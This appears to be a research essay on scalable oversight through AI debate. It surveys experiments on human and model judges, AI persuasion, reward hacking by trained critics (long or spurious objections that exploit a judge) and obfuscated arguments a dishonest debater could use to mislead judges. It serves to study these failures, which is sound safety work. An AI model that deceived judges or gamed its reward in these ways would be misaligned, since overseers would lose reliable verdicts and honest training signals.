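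The same applies to the last experiment, in which people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. That shows an effect on behavior, but it doesn't show that people were misled, because giving money to a charity isn't a mistake.

To measure how often the conversations misled people, the researchers would need to ask people afterwards whether they believed particular false claims, and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't heard the claims. The closest evidence they report is that people were very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly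 associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

People probably accepted some of those false claims, but these results can't show how many. The question about lying would miss anyone who doubted a claim but considered it an honest mistake. Accuracy also varied widely between AI models, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others much less accurate.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

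### How far does this limit the claim that people are robust?

People's resistance to word swaps and added sentences doesn't show that they would resist text optimised for their approval. Jia and Liang's added sentences lowered readers' scores by 3.4 points, while Wen and colleagues' arguments and programs raised evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers by 18 to 24 points. The comparison is rough because Jia and Liang's readers had only a paragraph to check and could ignore the added sentence, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to judge a whole argument or program without enough time to check it fully.

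The larger effect fits the shared-cue hypothesis. A reward model trained on people's verdicts probably relies on more of the cues people use than a sentiment classifier does, so text that exploits the reward model should be more likely to mislead people too. But the experiment didn't compare reward models that were more or less similar to people, and the difficulty of the task could explain much of the gap.

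More time would probably help evaluators judge answers correctly. The people who settled the correct answers to the reading questions had no time limit, so careful readers can work them out. But those people hadn't seen the optimised arguments, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether unhurried evaluators would resist them, so we don't know how much of the effect depends on haste.

Even a generous time limit may not give people enough time to check current models' claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims in each policy conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. That is about one claim every 23 seconds, so a person who wanted to check them all would have to do most of the work after the conversation ended.

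## What do these results say about human judges in debate?

These results make it plausible that AI systems trained to win debates could learn to make arguments that mislead human judges. The evidence is indirect, because nearly all debate experiments have used either model judges or debaters that weren't trained to win.

Unlike Wen and colleagues' evaluators, a judge in a debate also hears from an opposing debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so that training debaters to win would also train them to be truthful. Their theory assumes a judge who is limited but makes no errors, and the paper lists adversarial examples among the problems that debate doesn't address.

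### From model judges to human judges in four steps

The case for worrying about human judges runs as follows:

1. Automated search finds inputs that defeat model judges.
2. Training AI systems to win debates is a similar kind of search.
3. Human judges share the weaknesses that the search finds.
4. So trained debaters will find arguments that defeat human judges.

Search clearly defeats model judges, as the stock phrases in Zhao and colleagues' failed training run showed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar problem in debate itself. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts.) They trained one model to play two roles, a generator that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that argues against the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The generator's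 reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's reward was the rest.

In early runs, the critic's replies grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training will probably end this way unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

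Training a debater is like searching for a word-substitution attack, since both keep whatever raises the judge's score, whether or not it is true. But the attack program works on one text at a time and can use a swap that would fail on any other text. Training rewards habits that win across thousands of questions, so it should favor exploiting weaknesses that affect many judgments, such as a preference for longer arguments, over tricks that work only once.

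The argument's least secure step is the claim that people share the models' weaknesses. Like some model judges, people prefer answers with lists, but they don't share those models' strong preference for jargon. A search against a model may therefore exploit a weakness that people don't have, and miss weaknesses that only people have. The conclusion may still be true, but it doesn't follow if people and models share only some weaknesses.

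The argument also depends on a trick helping the wrong side more than the right one. If a judge likes long arguments, an honest debater can write long ones too, and the judge's accuracy may not change. In the mathematics experiment, only the critic benefited from the trick, and the critic's job was to attack the solution even when it was correct.

### How people and models judged the same debates

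*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model judges directly. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI system argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

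The table shows how often the judges chose the right one of two answers.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |

People were 12 points more accurate than the models both unaided and with debate, but 24 points more accurate with consultancy. So the models were especially vulnerable when they were given only one side. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time, and the models' accuracy was close to that.

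The comparison is imperfect because the unaided human figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, while the main test used 47 questions and had only 21 people judging the debates. People also aren't always better judges than models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, while language models given the personas of such judges were right 78.5% of the time.

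The debaters in the main test by Khan and colleagues had no special training. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo generated 16 versions, and a preference model, also GPT-4-Turbo, selected the one it rated most persuasive. This was a small search against a model judge, and it didn't noticeably reduce human judges' accuracy. Across seven preliminary experiments and the main test, where selection ranged from none to the best of 16, people's accuracy in debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92%. Each experiment used different questions, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

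There is also some evidence that different things persuade people and models. The researchers rated debaters with the Elo system used in chess, based on how often model judges chose them:

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Claude 2.1 had a debater rating of 79 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60, so model judges should choose Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates between the two. But human judges were about equally accurate whether they read debates between two copies of Claude 2.1 or two copies of GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models would rank the debaters differently. This evidence is indirect, because two debaters can differ in persuasiveness and still leave judges equally accurate.

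The researchers read every transcript in which a human judge had reached the wrong answer. A mistake could have more than one cause. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. The researchers attributed only 5% to the judge's own false intuitions. Most mistakes looked like failures to make a good case for the truth, although the researchers might have missed subtle manipulation.

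### Who judged, and who trained the debaters?

Most other experiments leave out either the human judges or the training. In the earliest, two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, human debaters argued about reading questions for one or two turns before human judges. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited members of a university debate team and let the judge decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with human consultants. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two.

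GPT-4's poor lying probably explains part of that null result. Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. If judges can already tell that a consultant is lying, adding an opponent helps them little. Current models are much better at arguing, so the judges' success against GPT-4 shouldn't reassure anyone about them.

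Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest human experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants answered questions about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

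The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judges may have ended up little better than chance. The debate group also started well below 50%, while the consultancy group started slightly above it, so some of the debate group's rise could be a rebound from a starting score that was low by chance.

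The same paper reports mixed results for model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one set-up and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A developer who tested debate only on models could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much it helps human judges.

Two larger studies used only model judges and untrained debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where only the debaters could see a text, but had little or no advantage over this on the other tasks.

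Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped the judge in three pairs and had no effect in the other two.

Only a few experiments trained the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama 3 model to persuade a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. Training consultants in the same way didn't improve accuracy.

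A 2024 study by Rein, summarized in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), comes closest to testing whether training models to debate makes their arguments misleading to human judges. Rein applied RLHF to models that debated about code before people with no coding experience, and the findings were mostly negative. The training may have made the arguments misleading, or the judges may just not have been able to follow a discussion about code.

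| Study | Were the judges people? | Were the debaters trained against the judges? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two studies | Yes | No, the debaters were people | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | No, they were people or untrained GPT-4 | Gain over consultancy with human debaters, none with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | No, but a model picked the best of 16 arguments | Gain for both |
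| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | No | No | Gain over consultancy, but often none over answering alone |
| Arnesen and colleagues | No, a model trained on human verdicts | Yes | Gain of 4 points for debate, none for consultancy |
| Rein | Yes | RLHF, details not given in the summary | Mostly negative |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | No | Gain in three of five pairs |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | No | Yes | Less exploitation of the judge than with no critic, if critiques are short |
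| Carro and colleagues | People and models | No | Gain for people, mixed for models |

A null result in this table means that the experiment detected no benefit from debate over the comparison method. This can happen because the debaters were weak, the judges already knew the answer, or the experiment was small, so it doesn't mean that a debater fooled the judge. Successful manipulation should make judges perform worse than they do with comparable unoptimised arguments, but few of these experiments included such arguments.

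### Can an opponent expose the trick?

Human judges in debate have a protection that readers of attacked reviews didn't have, because an opponent can tell the judge about a trick she would have missed on her own. If one debater invents a statistic, the other has a strong incentive to point it out.

The training experiments partly support this. After the early failures, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words and compared the result with training in which the judge saw only the generator's solution. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The generator's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

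The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained also developed better habits than the consultants. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated themselves. The researchers then had the arguments judged by GPT-4o, although only GPT-4-Turbo had been used as a judge in training. Across stages of training, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned to persuade one particular judge, whereas the debaters had learned to argue in a way that works more generally. But the two judges are closely related models, so this is weak evidence about how people would judge the arguments.

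Yet judges seem to benefit mainly from seeing the other side's case, not from refutations. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge arguments from two consultants who defended opposite answers and never saw each other's arguments. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debates. Debates with only one turn, which leaves no chance to reply, worked as well as debates with two. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because the critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit.

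For debate to help, an opponent also has to recognize the trick, and the judge has to check the accusation. Elasky and colleagues found that debate didn't help in two pairs of models. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the objection as an opinion to report. These two conditions are a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from only five pairs. People could easily do something similar, and may settle on a view between those of two confident experts instead of checking either one.

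Human judges can also lose the protection debate offers by deciding too soon. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the debates with human debaters that the judge got wrong, the judge had decided after a single round, before either side could reply. Requiring a second round would be an easy fix.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose an AI debater wants to convince a judge that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If all 1,000 claims were true, the number would be prime, but one of them is false.

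The honest debater can run a standard test that proves the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. This shows that one of the claims is false, but the debater can't identify which. A debater that could always find the false claim could keep dividing that range until it found the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers that large. The judge understands every claim, but even if she could check 20 of them at random, she would have only a 2% chance of catching the false one.

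Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument and give a simpler version of the same example. They don't think this particular argument would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that its own proof is far easier to check than a search for factors. Their more serious examples come from physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, for every physics question they had studied, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that the judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

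They also describe a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then supports that claim with further claims chosen in the same way. After many repetitions, it has probably relied on several false claims, but neither debater knows which ones are false.

A judge can't protect herself by rejecting every long argument, because honest arguments are often long too. But if she is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. She would have to be nearly certain of every step to trust the conclusion, and the dishonest debater can truthfully point this out about an honest argument.

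Adversarial text works because the model, or perhaps the reader, responds wrongly to words on the page. An obfuscated argument can mislead a judge even if she reads every sentence correctly and weighs each claim sensibly. The text contains nothing odd for her to notice, since the dishonest debater relies on what its opponent can't find out. Being a better reader, or having none of the biases that model judges have, would therefore not help her. Extra time helps only if she has enough to check nearly everything.

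This gives trained debaters a way to defeat human judges even if people share none of the models' weaknesses. The larger experiments have shown little sign of it so far. Michael and colleagues classed 4% of the debates between people that their judges got wrong, a single debate, as hard for an attentive judge to follow. Khan and colleagues put 9% of their misjudged debates in the same category. But these experiments were unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments, because the questions were about short stories, where one good quotation can settle the answer, and nobody had trained the debaters to confuse judges.

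*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives debate rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. The proof depends on stability assumptions, so it doesn't cover every argument, and it can't show how people would judge debates under these rules.

### When a model stands in for the human judge

Training debaters directly against human judges would take a great deal of people's time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in their whole study, and these took more than a thousand hours, or over nine minutes each. Each of the two rounds of training by Arnesen and colleagues added 7,512 pairs of arguments, and scoring one pair could require verdicts on several debates. Developers are therefore likely to train a model on a limited number of human verdicts and let it judge the rest.

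A trick that defeats this stand-in can ruin the training even if no person would fall for it. Suppose, for example, that a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and that a generator receives a reward of 1 each time the judge accepts its solution. The average reward is then 0.6 higher for a correct solution than for a wrong one. Now suppose the critic learns a trick that makes the judge reject 95% of solutions, whether correct or wrong, and the judge decides the other 5% as before. The average reward falls to 0.045 for a correct solution and 0.015 for a wrong one, a difference of only 0.03, so the generator has very little to learn from.

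Some of the judges in Zhao and colleagues' study accepted a colon as a solution. If the stand-in judge likewise accepted a colon as a convincing reply, the critic could win debates by writing colons. A person reading the debates would notice the problem immediately, but there may be no one reading them during training. The harm then is that the system hasn't learned to be truthful, even if it has deceived no one.

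A model's weaknesses could undermine debate whether or not people share them. A shared weakness could mislead human judges directly, and one that only models have could still spoil the training meant to make debaters honest. Evidence that people resist an attack is therefore reassuring about debates that people judge, but much less so about debaters trained against a model judge.

Developers can look for such tricks by having people judge a sample of the debates and comparing their verdicts with the stand-in's. They would need to do this repeatedly, because a stand-in that agrees with people on ordinary answers may still fail on the unusual ones that training is likely to produce. Spot checks should catch stray colons easily, but a slight preference for long critiques could go unnoticed for a long time.

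The developer could also stop training early, but would have to know when. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues could see accuracy peak and then fall because their mathematics problems had known answers. The tasks where people most need help from debate may not have known answers.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that weak models used as judges may follow arguments too poorly to give a useful training signal, and that the gap between a weak and a strong model may not resemble the gap between people and a far more capable system. It therefore calls for experiments with people, partly to find out whether they are capable enough as judges for debate to help them.

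### An experiment that would test the inference

None of the debate experiments above compares how people respond to arguments optimised against a model judge and to matched arguments that nobody optimised. A direct test could work like this:

1. The researchers choose questions with answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion and that people can't easily answer unaided.
2. They train a debater to win over a model judge, then collect its arguments for the wrong answers, including those that fail to convince the judge.
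3. For each argument, they produce a control from the same model before training, for the same wrong answer and with similar length and polish.
4. They set both versions against the same honest debater, which can reply to what it reads.
5. People judge the debates, some with a time limit and some without. Nobody sees the same question twice.
6. A second model judge, which played no part in the training, decides the same debates.

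Close matching can hide an effect. If the debater has learned only to write at greater length, a control of the same length will contain the same trick, and the experiment will find no difference. A second set of controls that keep their natural length would reveal the effect.

The second model judge is included so that the transfer ratio is fair. If the optimised arguments raise its error rate by 50 percentage points, and the ratio for people is about 0.1, as it was for Jia and Liang's added sentences, human judges' error rate would rise by about 5 points. Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so the experiment should be able to detect a rise from 12% to 17%.

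The number of judgements needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.12 and p₂ is 0.17. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 770 independent judgements per group. A rise of 18 points, the smallest effect that Wen and colleagues found, would need fewer than 80. A rise of 2 points would need about 4,400, so an experiment with 770 per group could easily miss it.

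Several judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better judges than others. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and each group needs about 1,500 judgements. Judgements of the same question are correlated too, so researchers would also need many more questions than the 47 that Khan and colleagues used.

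Optimised and control arguments would each be judged with and without a time limit, making four groups and about 6,000 judgements in all, slightly fewer than Khan and colleagues collected. That would be enough to detect a 5-point effect among judges with a time limit or among those without one, but showing that the time limit makes the effect 5 points larger would take roughly twice as many judgements.
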